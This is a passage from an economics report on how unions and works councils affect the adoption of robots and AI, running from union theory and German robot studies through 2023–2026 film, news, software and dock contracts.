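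The theories also treat competition between firms differently. Parker expects members to gain from a more competitive employer, but those gains may come at other members' expense if the union also represents workers at competing firms. Parker's argument would still hold for an industry losing customers to imports or to a different product, as soft coal was in the 1950s.

Parker's assumption seems more realistic for a machine that replaces one job, and Dowrick and Spencer's for a technology that makes nearly everyone in an industry somewhat more productive. The historical cases do not settle the dispute. Parker's main example of acceptance, the AFL-CIO, was a national federation, which Dowrick and Spencer would also have expected to welcome new technology. The United Mine Workers represented many occupations across most of an industry and accepted machines, as Parker would expect. But John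 L. Lewis cared much more about miners' wages than about how many miners had jobs, and a union with those preferences also accepts machines in Dowrick and Spencer's model.

The Pacific longshoremen, who are hard to explain with Parker's theory, do not fit Dowrick and Spencer's prediction either, since they bargained with nearly every employer on the coast and still accepted machinery. The model rules out a deal like theirs because it assumes that the two sides cannot commit to future wages. If they can commit, the elasticity of demand matters less to the union, because the employer can afford to compensate union members whenever the machine saves more than they lose.

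## Measured effects of worker representation on automation, from the 1980s to 2026

Hold-up should be especially severe for research and development (R&D), because a company cannot resell a failed experiment or recover the salaries it has paid its engineers. American studies from the mid-1980s onwards found that unionised companies spent less on R&D than comparable companies without unions. *Unions and Innovation* (Doucouliagos and Laroche, 2013), a meta-analysis, pooled such results with others from Britain, Canada and Germany. Unions were associated with lower investment in innovation in all four countries, but the effect had been shrinking, and it was larger where labour markets were more flexible.

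*The Economics of Trade Unions*, by Doucouliagos, Freeman and Laroche, reports an average partial correlation of −0.09 between unionisation and innovation, based on 208 estimates from 25 studies. A partial correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together after researchers allow for other influences, such as firm size. The average was −0.12 in American studies and −0.02 in British ones. The correlation also moved towards zero by about 0.009 a year, which is fast relative to its initial size.

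For American firms, the estimated correlation between unionisation and R&D spending was −0.22, but the correlation with the number of patents and innovations was only −0.08. Unionised firms may have dropped mostly the research least likely to produce anything, although patent counts are a crude measure and could miss part of the loss.

One explanation for the difference between countries is that American unions usually bargain with a single company, which may have to share the gains from an invention with its workers. In much of Europe, industry-wide agreements set most wages, so a company that becomes more productive can keep paying the same wages as its competitors. In Haucap and Wey's (2004) model, companies have the strongest incentive to innovate when one union sets a uniform wage for a whole industry. Another possible reason is that German employers and unions cooperate more than American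 ones do.

The evidence of harm is weaker for buildings and equipment. The average correlation across 20 studies was about −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although studies of whole industries found a larger negative effect than studies of firms. If unions regularly kept out useful machines, productivity should also grow more slowly where they are strong. Published estimates show slower growth on average, but the most precise ones are close to zero. Doucouliagos and colleagues attribute the difference to researchers and journals leaving out results that showed no effect. After correcting for this, they found no link between unions and productivity growth.

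R&D is also an imperfect measure of automation because it produces new goods as well as new ways of making them, and most employers buy machines that someone else designed. The few recent studies of innovation in production methods are more favourable to unions. Berton and colleagues (2021) found that unions were associated with more such innovation in Italy, and Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2021) found the same in Britain and Norway.

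### Robots in German plants

The most detailed evidence on automation itself comes from *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025). The paper uses an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces, which included questions about robots in 2019, to identify plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It links the survey to social security records, which follow people from one employer to the next.

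The study covered production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at their plant for at least two years before it began using robots, which excluded specialists hired to run them. It paired each worker with one at a plant that had never used robots. Both had the same sex, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay, experience and plant size. Either both plants had a works council or neither did. The final sample contained 17,721 workers at 718 plants.

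Among plants with a works council, comparing workers at robot plants with the workers they are paired with gives the effect of robots. The same comparison among plants without a council gives the effect there. Subtracting the second effect from the first shows how much difference the council made.

At plants with a works council, robots made incumbent workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay, but they had no such effect at plants without one. About 12 percent of workers left their plant within three years, so 4 points would mean roughly a third fewer departures. The share of incumbents who had a job anywhere fell by about 1 point over three years at plants without a council and did not change at plants with one. ZEW's *Technologisation*, a press summary from the Mannheim institute where Schlenker works, makes the stronger claim that robots often bring job cuts and that works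 councils prevent them.

Without a works council, robots made workers aged 55 and over about 3 percentage points less likely to have a job three years later. Works councils kept younger and older workers at their plants at similar rates, but this mattered more to the older ones because younger people who lost their jobs usually found others.

Works councils had no measurable effect on production workers' wages overall. But workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 percent more than they would have without a council. After robots arrived, their pay stayed roughly level at plants with a council and fell at plants without one. Works councils do not negotiate wages, but they have a say in each worker's pay grade and can resist a downgrade. The estimates for older workers were similar but less precise. These results cover only people who stayed at their original plant.

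### What the plants did differently

Works councils did not seem to reduce the use of robots. Plants with and without them were about equally likely to adopt robots, and adopters had similar numbers of robots per worker. However, the share of robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher at plants with a council. Fenced robots tend to be larger and more productive than the cheaper robots that work alongside people.

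Findeisen and colleagues think works councils may discourage what economists call "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but barely raises productivity. Suppose one robot costs 90 and saves 100 in wages, while a better one costs 120 and saves 150. A plant that could dismiss the displaced workers would profit from either robot. If a works council gets the plant to spend 20 on retraining them, the plant would lose 10 on the first robot but still earn 10 on the second.

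The plants' training and productivity fit this explanation. Both were higher at robot-adopting plants with a works council than at similar adopters without one, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Difference at plants with a works council | Before robots | Around adoption | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers receiving training | +5 points | +15 points | +7 points |
| Value added per worker | +12 percent | +16 percent | +30 percent |

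The training gap widened from 5 to 15 points as the robots arrived, then mostly closed. Workers may also have been more eager to learn plant-specific skills once they expected to stay. But these comparisons cover fewer than 300 plants and their margins of error overlap heavily, so the surge in training and the later rise in productivity could partly be chance.

Existing workers' better prospects came partly at the expense of job seekers. Total employment changed by about the same amount at plants with and without a works council, but those with one hired fewer new workers around the time of adoption. In a policy summary of the research, Findeisen and colleagues add that works councils limited the earnings gains of non-production workers, which kept inequality from rising.

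In *Robots and unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2023) compared 27 European countries and found that when robots spread, young and less-educated workers lost more industrial jobs where unions were strong.

### When workers are hard to replace

The works councils' effect on retention depended on the local labour market. Findeisen and colleagues measured the number of vacancies per job seeker in the occupations each plant employed. Works councils clearly raised retention in the quarter of plants where replacements were easiest to find. The effect was weaker when the researchers widened this group to half of the plants. Where workers were scarce, plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their staff.

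Works councils made the most difference in places where many toolmakers were looking for work, perhaps because councils keep their legal rights when a strike threat is usually weakest. In these places, managers may prefer to hire someone who already knows the new equipment rather than retrain a current employee. Where toolmakers are scarce, managers already have reason to retrain the ones they have, so a council adds little.

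A plant has a works council only if its employees take the initiative to elect one, so plants with councils are not a random sample. In 2015 councils represented 9 percent of workers at plants with five to 50 employees and 89 percent at those with more than 500. Plants with councils also tend to be more productive and to pay better. Pairing each worker with one from a plant with the same council status deals with part of this problem. But if plants with councils mostly bought robots to expand while the others bought them to cut costs, that difference could explain the results.

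Findeisen and colleagues checked for this by controlling for plant size and for investment in property and computing at the time the robots arrived. The retention effect remained, though with the investment measures it appeared more gradually and was estimated less precisely. They calculated their margins of error from pairs of workers. Because everyone at a plant shares the same robots and council, the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

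Genz and colleagues (2019) also studied Germany but looked at a wider range of digital technology. They found that works councils reduced its use overall but increased it at workplaces where many people did physically demanding jobs. A council might reasonably welcome a machine that lifts heavy parts and object to software that does clerical work, but the two studies' results could also differ because they covered different technologies.

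### Do represented workplaces automate more?

Across Europe, workplaces with employee representatives, such as union delegates or works councils, are more likely to use robots than similar workplaces without them. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) found this in *Robots and Worker Voice*, using a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries. Workplaces with representatives were also more likely to use AI software to analyse data.

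Representation might increase automation, although simple hold-up theory predicts the opposite. Representatives may raise wages, which makes machines more attractive. They may make dismissals harder, so employers have less reason to prefer people to robots for flexibility. Employers might also buy robots to weaken a workforce that strikes. Or representatives may help to organise training and redesign jobs, so that new equipment works better and workers resist it less.

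Belloc and colleagues looked for signs of each explanation in the survey. The link between worker representation and robot use remained after they controlled for representatives' influence over dismissals, and a history of strikes did not explain it. The link was strongest in countries that set wages centrally, where workplace representatives have little control over pay, so high wages are an unlikely cause. It largely disappeared once they controlled for representatives' influence over training, work organisation and working hours, which is the best evidence for the cooperative explanation.

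The survey cannot show that representatives caused the automation. Profitable, well-managed companies might be more likely both to have representatives and to buy robots. As a partial check, Belloc and colleagues used industry-level wage agreements, which make workplace representation more likely, and found the same positive effect. But these agreements may also raise wages, which could encourage automation whether or not a workplace has representatives.

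Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Presidente (2023) found more robots per worker where unions and labour protections were strong, especially in industries whose capital is hard to resell. He suggests that employers use robots to escape hold-up, since fewer people can stop a machine that needs few operators. Traverso and colleagues (2021) found that strict employment protection was associated with fewer robots, perhaps because it raised the cost of reorganising a workforce. *The robots strike back?* (2026) examines whether industrial action leads European employers to automate, and whether the effect depends on national institutions.

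In Italy, workers can generally set up workplace representation in firms with more than 15 employees, so firms just above that size are more likely to have it than firms just below. In later work, Belloc, Burdin and Landini compared firms on either side of this threshold and estimated that representation raised the adoption of advanced digital technology by about 3 to 6 percentage points. However, stricter rules on unfair dismissal begin at the same size, so the comparison also captures their effect.

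Other economists estimated that worker representation raised the same Italian firms' chance of adopting advanced technology by 15 percentage points a year. They based the estimate on how common representation was in each firm's region and industry, and on blood donations in each province in 1995, reasoning that where people gave more blood, workers would be more willing to organise for one another's benefit. Part of the increase came from computer security, which has little to do with replacing workers. The estimate also assumes that public-spirited provinces were not quicker to adopt technology for any other reason, such as better local government or more trust between firms.

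These Italian results may not apply in the United States, because Italian workplace representatives have little power over basic wages and deal mainly with matters such as training and bonuses. An American union that negotiates the whole wage with one company has more opportunity to claim the gains from the company's investments.

Studies have also examined whether unions change what happens to workers when robots are adopted. Lewandowski and Szymczak found that where unionisation was high, robots pushed fewer people out of traditional full-time jobs into other arrangements. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026) uses data on 24.5 million workers in 15 European countries between 2006 and 2018 to examine how unions influence the effects of robots. It considers both union membership and the share of workers covered by collective agreements, which can be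 very different. In France, for example, few workers belong to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all workers.

### Robots reduce union membership

Automation can also weaken the unions that might bargain over it. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) studied union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish only national figures, so the researchers estimated density for each region and industry. They used a large survey to calculate how likely workers were to be members, based on their age, sex, education, job, industry and region, and census data to count how many workers of each type lived in a region. Their regional estimates closely matched separate data from Norway, Finland and Britain.

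The researchers measured a region's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's past share of local jobs by the number of robots that industry later added per worker nationally. If a tenth of a region's workers once made cars, and carmakers added 20 robots per 1,000 workers, the car industry would contribute 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure. Using old employment shares prevents later changes in the local economy from affecting the measure. They also used trends such as computer prices to isolate the part of robot adoption that came from technical progress.

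Union density fell more in regions that were more exposed to robots. A rise in exposure of one standard deviation lowered density by about a third of a standard deviation. Employment was moving from industries with many union members to industries with few. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear evidence that workers were leaving unions within the industries that adopted robots.

The share of workers in a union can fall when jobs move between industries, even if membership within each industry is unchanged. If 30 percent of a region's workers are in manufacturing, where half belong to a union, and the rest are in services, where a fifth do, union density is 29 percent. If manufacturing's share then falls to 25 percent, density drops to 27.5 percent. *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, published by IZA World of Labor, notes that growing services such as shops, restaurants and personal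 care often have small workplaces and high staff turnover, which make it hard to organise a union. In Germany, workers who move to such workplaces are also much less likely to have a works council.

Another analysis of the same period compared occupations and found no significant association between exposure to automation and changes in union membership. This is compatible with the regional result, because a shift of jobs between industries can lower union density across a region without making workers in any particular occupation less inclined to join a union.

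American unions seem to have lost members for a different reason. Balcázar's *Unions and robots* argues that robots make skilled workers more productive, so these workers lose more earnings when they spend time on union activity. Using data from 2004 to 2014, Balcázar estimates that one additional robot per 1,000 workers a year reduced the unionisation rate by 0.07 percentage points. The American rate was falling by about 0.3 points a year on average. The same increase in robots made members of Congress 2 points less likely to vote in line with unions' interests, which could make it harder for unions to win legal rights over the next technology.

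### Unions and investment in AI

The main study of American unions and AI investment finds that unionised firms invest more cautiously, but that their AI investment adds more to firm value. Park, Lee and colleagues, in *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, measured public companies' AI investment by the AI-related skills of their staff, and compared changes in investment and firm value over several years following unionisation. Firms were most cautious where employees felt their jobs were insecure and where AI was more likely to disrupt the business. The added value was greatest in unionised firms that involved employees in decisions and whose staff were satisfied with their job security.

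An earlier version of the paper, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, interpreted the caution as resistance and described unions as constraining AI investment. The newer version interprets it as additional scrutiny of investment decisions. The results could support either reading, since a union that delays a project may be protecting jobs, pointing out a flaw in the plan, or both.

A unionised firm can earn a higher average return on its AI projects without gaining more from AI in total. Suppose a company has five possible AI projects of equal cost, which would add 30, 20, 10, 5 and −5 to its value. If it carries out all five, it gains 60, or 12 per project. If union scrutiny stops the last two, it still gains 60, but the average rises to 20. If scrutiny also stops the third, the average rises to 25, but the total falls to 50 and shareholders are worse off.

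Employees may also vote to unionise because they expect their employer to automate, so unionised firms could already differ from the others before the vote. Counting AI skills probably works better for companies that build their own systems than for those that subscribe to a chatbot. These problems make it hard to interpret the contrast with Europe, where workplaces with representatives were more likely to use AI for data analysis. The European survey recorded whether a workplace used such software, which is a poor measure of how much it invested.

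No study of AI and works councils is yet comparable to the one on German robots, but several groups are researching the subject. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin surveyed German workplaces for *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, which covers works councils' access to information about AI, their expertise and the agreements they have signed. According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, the study found that employees' acceptance of AI often depends on whether the works council is involved. In a separate German survey, managers and works councils mostly cooperated over AI in about half the workplaces. In the other half, managers did not regularly involve the council when introducing technology, and the two sides disagreed more.

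*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' attempts to influence AI tools at three German information and communications companies. In *When Technology Manages*, Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani are studying how unions respond to technology that replaces, assists or monitors workers. The distinction between these three uses could help explain why works councils welcome some systems and oppose others.

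The German workplace survey behind the robot study now covers generative AI. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* that one in four workplaces uses it, and that about half of these offer or plan to offer training. Researchers could eventually repeat the comparison of plants with and without works councils for AI. They may find it harder to date AI's arrival, because plant managers know when their first robot was installed, but employees may have been using a chatbot for months before their employer bought one.

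## AI clauses in film, news and software contracts, 2023–2026

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which the studios had hardly begun to use. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. The strikes overlapped, and together they disrupted the industry for 191 days. Both unions bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the major studios and streaming services, so their terms covered most of the competing employers at once, as the contracts on the Pacific docks had.

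TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* traces the 2023 deadlock over AI to studios' reluctance to write rules for technology that nobody has used yet. The unions had good reason to want rules early, since Peitchinis had found that unions that waited for a machine to arrive had little left to win. Mike Schur, a television writer on the WGA's bargaining committee, thought that by the next talks, in 2026, the studios might tell writers "we don't need you".

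### What the strikes won

Writers expected studios to generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them. As Reynolds explains in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, a revision pays much less than an original script. The 2023 contract removed most of this saving by treating the writer who receives an AI draft as the screenplay's first writer. For example, if a first draft costs a studio $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000, the studio could have saved $60,000 without the new rules by paying a writer only to rewrite an AI draft. Under the contract, it owes that writer the full $100,000.

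The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, lists the other terms. AI-generated text cannot reduce a writer's credit, and a studio must disclose any it gives to a writer. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to. The writers held out for their standard rate on scripts that a machine had started, much as the Webbs had advised handworkers to do in the 1890s.

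Reynolds points out that the pay rule covers only AI material that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio might avoid the rule by publishing an AI-written story before hiring someone to adapt it. The AI rules also protect only the writers a studio hires and don't require it to hire any. Some television writers are better protected by an older kind of clause, a manning rule, which requires certain series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. The WGA reports that the 2026 contract extends this rule to more pay-television and streaming series from January 2027.

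Actors were more concerned about digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. In October 2023 the studios offered to obtain consent before making or reusing a replica. SAG-AFTRA objected that the studios wanted consent for every later film in a franchise on an actor's first day, when few actors were in a position to refuse.

The final contract required actors' consent to be scanned but did not remove the pressure to agree. SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer could still refuse to hire anyone who declined a scan. Actors would at least know about the scan before taking the job. Producers who wanted to use wholly synthetic performers, which do not copy a particular actor, had to notify SAG-AFTRA and give it a chance to bargain.

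The Directors Guild of America (DGA) had settled before either of the other unions, without a strike. Its contract included a jurisdiction clause that reserved members' duties for people rather than software. But studios only had to consult directors about using AI in creative work, and some members complained that this did not give them the final say.

### The contracts of 2026

All three unions replaced these agreements in 2026 without striking, and accepted four-year terms instead of the usual three. Screen Daily reported that the studios had wanted five years from the writers. The WGA's main concern was its health fund, which was running short because fewer writers had work and medical costs were rising. It won at least $321 million in additional contributions, including $280 million of new money from the companies. On AI, it kept the 2023 terms and added one clause. The A.V. Club's *Here's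 what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the contract summary as "fairly light on language about artificial intelligence".

The writers' contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The WGA (2026) announced in April that members had approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38 percent. No more than about 43 percent of members voted, and the 4,738 votes cast were far fewer than the roughly 9,000 in 2023.

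The actors' contract runs until 30 June 2030. Media City Groove reports that 91.42 percent voted for it on a turnout of 19.25 percent. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA reported 78.33 percent in favour of the previous contract on a turnout of 38.15 percent. As a share of everyone eligible, votes against fell from 8.3 percent to 1.7 percent, and votes in favour fell from 29.9 percent to 17.6 percent. The low turnout therefore doesn't suggest much organised opposition, although some actors thought four years was too long when AI was changing so fast.

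The DGA (2026) announced in June that its members had ratified their contract "overwhelmingly", without giving figures. The new terms are stronger than those of 2023. According to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, directors now control any AI-generated footage for their projects, and studios must tell them before hiring them whether and how a production will use AI. In its summary for members, *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), the guild states the principle as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Employers will also pay for a skills programme for directors.

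### Notice without a price

A new clause in the writers' contract requires a studio to notify the union in writing if it licenses scripts as training material for AI (WGA, 2026). The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

The duty to notify applies only if the studio receives payment, the buyer is not an affiliate, and the buyer is training a commercial system that the public can use to create new material. A studio would not have to notify the union if it trained its own internal system on old scripts or licensed them to a sister company. The union might still hear about these projects, because studios must meet it on request at least twice a year to discuss how they use AI. The notification clause sets no deadline and gives the union no power to stop a licence or claim a share of the money.

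Actors won an almost identical clause, and directors a similar one. The studios refused to share any revenue from licensing. People close to the talks told TheWrap that the studios did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals before they had found a way to earn steady income from licensing. They had some evidence that this was difficult, since Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI collapsed when OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. But the contracts last until 2030, so if licensing becomes profitable before then, the unions will have a right to discuss the money but no agreed share of it. The WGA has kept its right to argue that using writers' work to train AI is illegal or breaches the contract.

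Staff on the podcast *Snap Judgment*, a much smaller group of workers, seem to have won more. *It's in Your Contract*, an article by the Communications Workers of America, reports that they negotiated protection against the transfer of their work to AI models.

### Synthetic actors and digital replicas

In 2026, SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose that producers who used a synthetic performer pay a union fund what a human actor would have earned. The proposal was called the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It resembled the fee that record companies agreed to pay after the recording ban of 1942–44, but it would have been much higher relative to the wages at stake. The studios rejected it, again because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

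Instead, the two sides agreed on a test. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". They must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. They must also show that the synthetic adds value compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. A producer who argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a person would therefore have to explain why a replica could not do it.

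If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's pay for the role. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty will itself deter producers.

The deterrent depends on how likely a producer thinks it is to lose a case. If an actor would have earned $10,000, the Tilly Tax would have made a producer pay $10,000 for using a synthetic instead, saving it nothing on wages. Under the agreed clause, a producer that saw a one-in-four chance of losing would face the same average cost only if it expected a loss to bring damages of $40,000. Legal fees and delay add to the deterrent, but a few rulings in producers' favour would weaken it.

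The definition of a synthetic also leaves producers some room to avoid the test. A generated character with a human voice does not count as a synthetic, although the union contract covers the voice actor. A producer could therefore hire one voice actor and generate the rest of the performance.

The rules on replicas are more definite. Producers could previously use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor, but they will need consent for films and series that start shooting from July 2027. When they use a replica they did not make, such as one an actor already owns, they must pay at least the minimum rate for a day's acting, plus residuals (payments for reruns and other reuse). This price was previously negotiable. Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, though they don't have to volunteer it.

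Another new rule protects the union's ability to strike. Producers may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Otherwise a studio with a library of scans might keep producing through a strike, as New York's *Daily News* kept publishing through one in 1974. The rule does not cover synthetic performers.

### The Politico arbitration

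Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Because the contract requires this bargaining, the union did not have to argue over whether American law requires employers to bargain about automation. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

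The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, over two tools. One, "Live Summaries", produced running coverage of the Democratic convention that month and of the vice-presidential debate in the autumn. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles.

An arbitrator ruled for the union at Politico on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had launched two AI tools, one for summaries and one for subscriber reports, without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. Politico had displayed the summaries prominently on its home page without an editor checking them, and had left factual errors uncorrected. According to Talking Biz News, the union had alleged before the hearing that one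 summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide prohibits, and that Politico had quietly removed mistakes instead of publishing corrections. The subscriber reports also contained "glaring errors".

The arbitrator left the two sides to work out a remedy. After several months of talks, Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. NewsGuild announced the agreement in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Most published detail about the case comes from the union, but the withdrawal of both tools is a clear result.

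The union got more than it would have if Politico had followed their contract. The company could have given notice, bargained for 60 days and launched both tools with an editor checking the output. Skipping these steps put the union in a strong position to demand that the tools be removed. Politico may not have given up much, since Live Summaries had already stopped.

The ruling may also be less useful against better software. The arbitrator was judging tools from 2024, and wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", by which he meant accuracy and reliability. If a newer system made fewer mistakes than a human reporter, the union could still insist on notice, bargaining and an editor, but would find it harder to argue that the tool damaged the paper's journalism. The clause also does not guarantee anyone's job.

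### Other newsrooms and ZeniMax

The Politico journalists belong to the NewsGuild, part of the CWA. By July 2026 the NewsGuild counted roughly 85 to 90 contracts with AI language, according to Allwork.Space's *Union Contracts Emerge As One Of Workers’ Strongest AI Protections* (2026). The CWA had earlier counted 58. AI has become a common subject in newsroom bargaining, but the clauses counted vary greatly in strength.

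Newsroom unions are also still arguing over which jobs to protect. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that the union at *The Seattle Times* held a lunchtime picket on 30 September. The company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but this offer left out copy editors, photographers and others, so the union wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job. The union had not given up on these members, as Parker might have expected of a union with several occupations, although a lunchtime picket demands far less of members than a strike.

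Unions are much rarer in software, and computer occupations have some of the lowest rates of union representation in the United States. The main exception on AI is ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by Microsoft. The CWA negotiated an agreement with Microsoft on general principles for using AI at work, and union contracts at ZeniMax require notice when AI affects members' jobs. According to Allwork.Space's summary of an Axios report, ZeniMax must also negotiate with the union before introducing new AI systems, and AI must support employees rather than replace them.

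A promise that AI will only support people may be difficult to enforce. Suppose a tool lets eight game testers do the work of ten. If the company dismisses two testers, the union can argue that AI has replaced them. If two resign and the company hires no one, management can answer that AI has only supported the other eight. A limit on how many jobs the company may leave unfilled would settle the matter more clearly, as the car workers' one-for-two rule did in the 1980s.

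### How few clauses affect the pace

The table sorts the main AI clauses by whether an employer may use a system, how fast it may introduce one, and what terms apply to the workers. The Seattle entry is an offer from talks that were still under way.

| Clause | What it does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: AI drafts do not lower pay or credit | Sets a price | On what terms |
| Writers: no duty to write with AI | Forbids compulsion | On what terms |
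| All three film unions: notice of training licences | Requires discussion | On what terms |
| Actors: synthetics must add significant value | Forbids most uses and requires bargaining | Whether, and how fast |
| Actors: consent and pay for replicas | Forbids some uses and prices others | Whether, and on what terms |
| Actors: no replicas during strikes | Forbids | Whether |
| Directors: members' duties stay with a person | Forbids | Whether |
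| Directors: employer-funded training | Makes employers pay | On what terms |
| Politico: 60 days' notice and bargaining | Requires discussion | How fast |
| Politico: human oversight | Forbids unsupervised use | Whether |
| Seattle Times: no AI interviews or stories | Forbids | Whether |
| ZeniMax: notice and negotiation | Requires discussion | How fast |
| ZeniMax: AI supports employees | Forbids replacement in principle | Whether |

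Only three of the 13 clauses directly affect the pace of adoption, all by making the employer wait. Politico must give 60 days' notice, half of what federal law requires in Canada. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process for a synthetic performer to take about a month, which a producer would have to build into its shooting schedule. None of the clauses limits how many jobs an employer may cut in a year or ties job losses to attrition. The dubbing clause, the only one with a delayed start, gives producers extra time before they need actors' consent.

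Studios hire most film writers and actors for a single project, so there is no permanent workforce to shrink by attrition and no job to guarantee after filming ends. This is partly why the unions have concentrated on consent, credit and payment for each use. These terms can slow the adoption of AI indirectly, because a studio that owes a full writing fee for revising an AI draft has less reason to generate one.

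Newspapers and software companies have permanent staff, so their unions could seek the attrition rules and no-layoff guarantees that railway and dock workers won. Employers would probably resist. In *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, management lawyers at Jackson Lewis advise companies to expect continued demands over job protection as well as consent and pay.

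The Politico case also shows how slowly a union may be able to enforce even a simple waiting period. Fifteen months passed between the first grievances and the ruling, and the remedy took several more. The Report-Builder was apparently still available when the company agreed to close it. Even with a 60-day clause in the contract, an employer could therefore use a disputed tool for well over a year and redesign jobs around it. An American union could bargain for something like the Canadian labour board's power to halt a change, such as a fast hearing before an arbitrator who can suspend a tool until the case is over.

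## Robots and AI in ports, factories, hotels, hospitals and public offices, 2016–2026

A dock crane is easier to bargain over than a newsroom chatbot because it costs millions of dollars, has to be ordered long before it arrives, and is built in view of the workers it may replace. Dockworkers and car workers have therefore usually known what was coming, and they could stop a very expensive operation if they objected. Unions in hotels and hospitals more often face software that managers add gradually, and they have bargained mainly for earlier notice and consultation.

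### Two coasts, two rules

On the Pacific coast the employers' right to automate is settled. The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents port employers, says the union agreed to automation in 2008 in return for substantial benefits for longshoremen. The 1960 agreement had already let employers use labour-saving devices, but the newer wording specifically mentions robotic terminals, and in it the parties accept that these displace longshore work. The union's members gained the right to maintain and repair the machines. A weekly pay guarantee also covers eligible registered longshoremen who cannot get full-time work, whether or not technology is the cause.

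The repair clause probably protects the union better than it protects individual members. A crane driver is not necessarily a mechanic, and an employer is unlikely to buy a robotic crane that needs a mechanic for every driver it replaces.

The International Longshoremen's Association, on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, took a harder line. In October 2024 it held its first coastwide strike since 1977, and after three days the employers promised to raise wages by 62 percent over six years, or about 8.4 percent a year. The two sides postponed negotiations on automation, which broke down in November. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes the settlement they reached in January 2025, shortly before a second strike deadline. Union members approved the settlement the next month by a huge majority.

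| | Pacific coast | Atlantic and Gulf coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated equipment | Employers may introduce it | Not allowed if "devoid of human interaction" |
| Other new technology | Employers may introduce it | Needs the union's agreement or an arbitrator's decision |
| Jobs on the new machines | Union members maintain and repair them | One added job for each semi-automated crane |
| Income | Weekly pay guarantee | Royalties on all container tonnage |

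The employers agreed to the raise before the two sides settled automation, so it is hard to see the raise as something they gave in exchange for being allowed to bring in machines. The raise may even encourage them to automate more, since replacing a worker will save 62 percent more in wages by the end of the contract than it did at the start.

The Atlantic contract is strict about full automation but much looser about partial automation. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes do part of their work automatically, while operators watching a video feed lift and place the containers. One operator can handle several of these cranes, whereas an ordinary crane needs at least one operator of its own. The Port of Virginia already had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned to add 36. At one added job per crane, that would bring 152 jobs. Running the same number of ordinary cranes for two shifts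 a day would require at least 304 operators. In New Jersey, the added jobs are in maintenance.

This manning rule works partly as a tax. If a worker costs an employer $150,000 a year, each new crane has to save more than that to pay for itself. The employer would still buy a crane that was much better than the old kind, but not one that was only slightly better. German works councils may have had a similar effect on factory robots.

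Arbitration also makes the clause on other technology weaker than the veto the railroad telegraphers proposed. The union can delay a machine and argue against it, but an outside arbitrator makes the final decision.

### Counting jobs at automated terminals

The Pacific coast employers' association, the PMA, and the longshoremen's union have each paid for a study of the automated terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach. The PMA's study, by Michael Nacht, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, and a co-author, found that the automated terminals handled 44 percent more containers than the ports' other terminals during the pandemic, and that longshoremen's paid hours grew more than twice as fast there between 2015 and 2021. The union's study, by the Economic Roundtable, a research group in Los Angeles, concluded in 2022 that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at two terminals.

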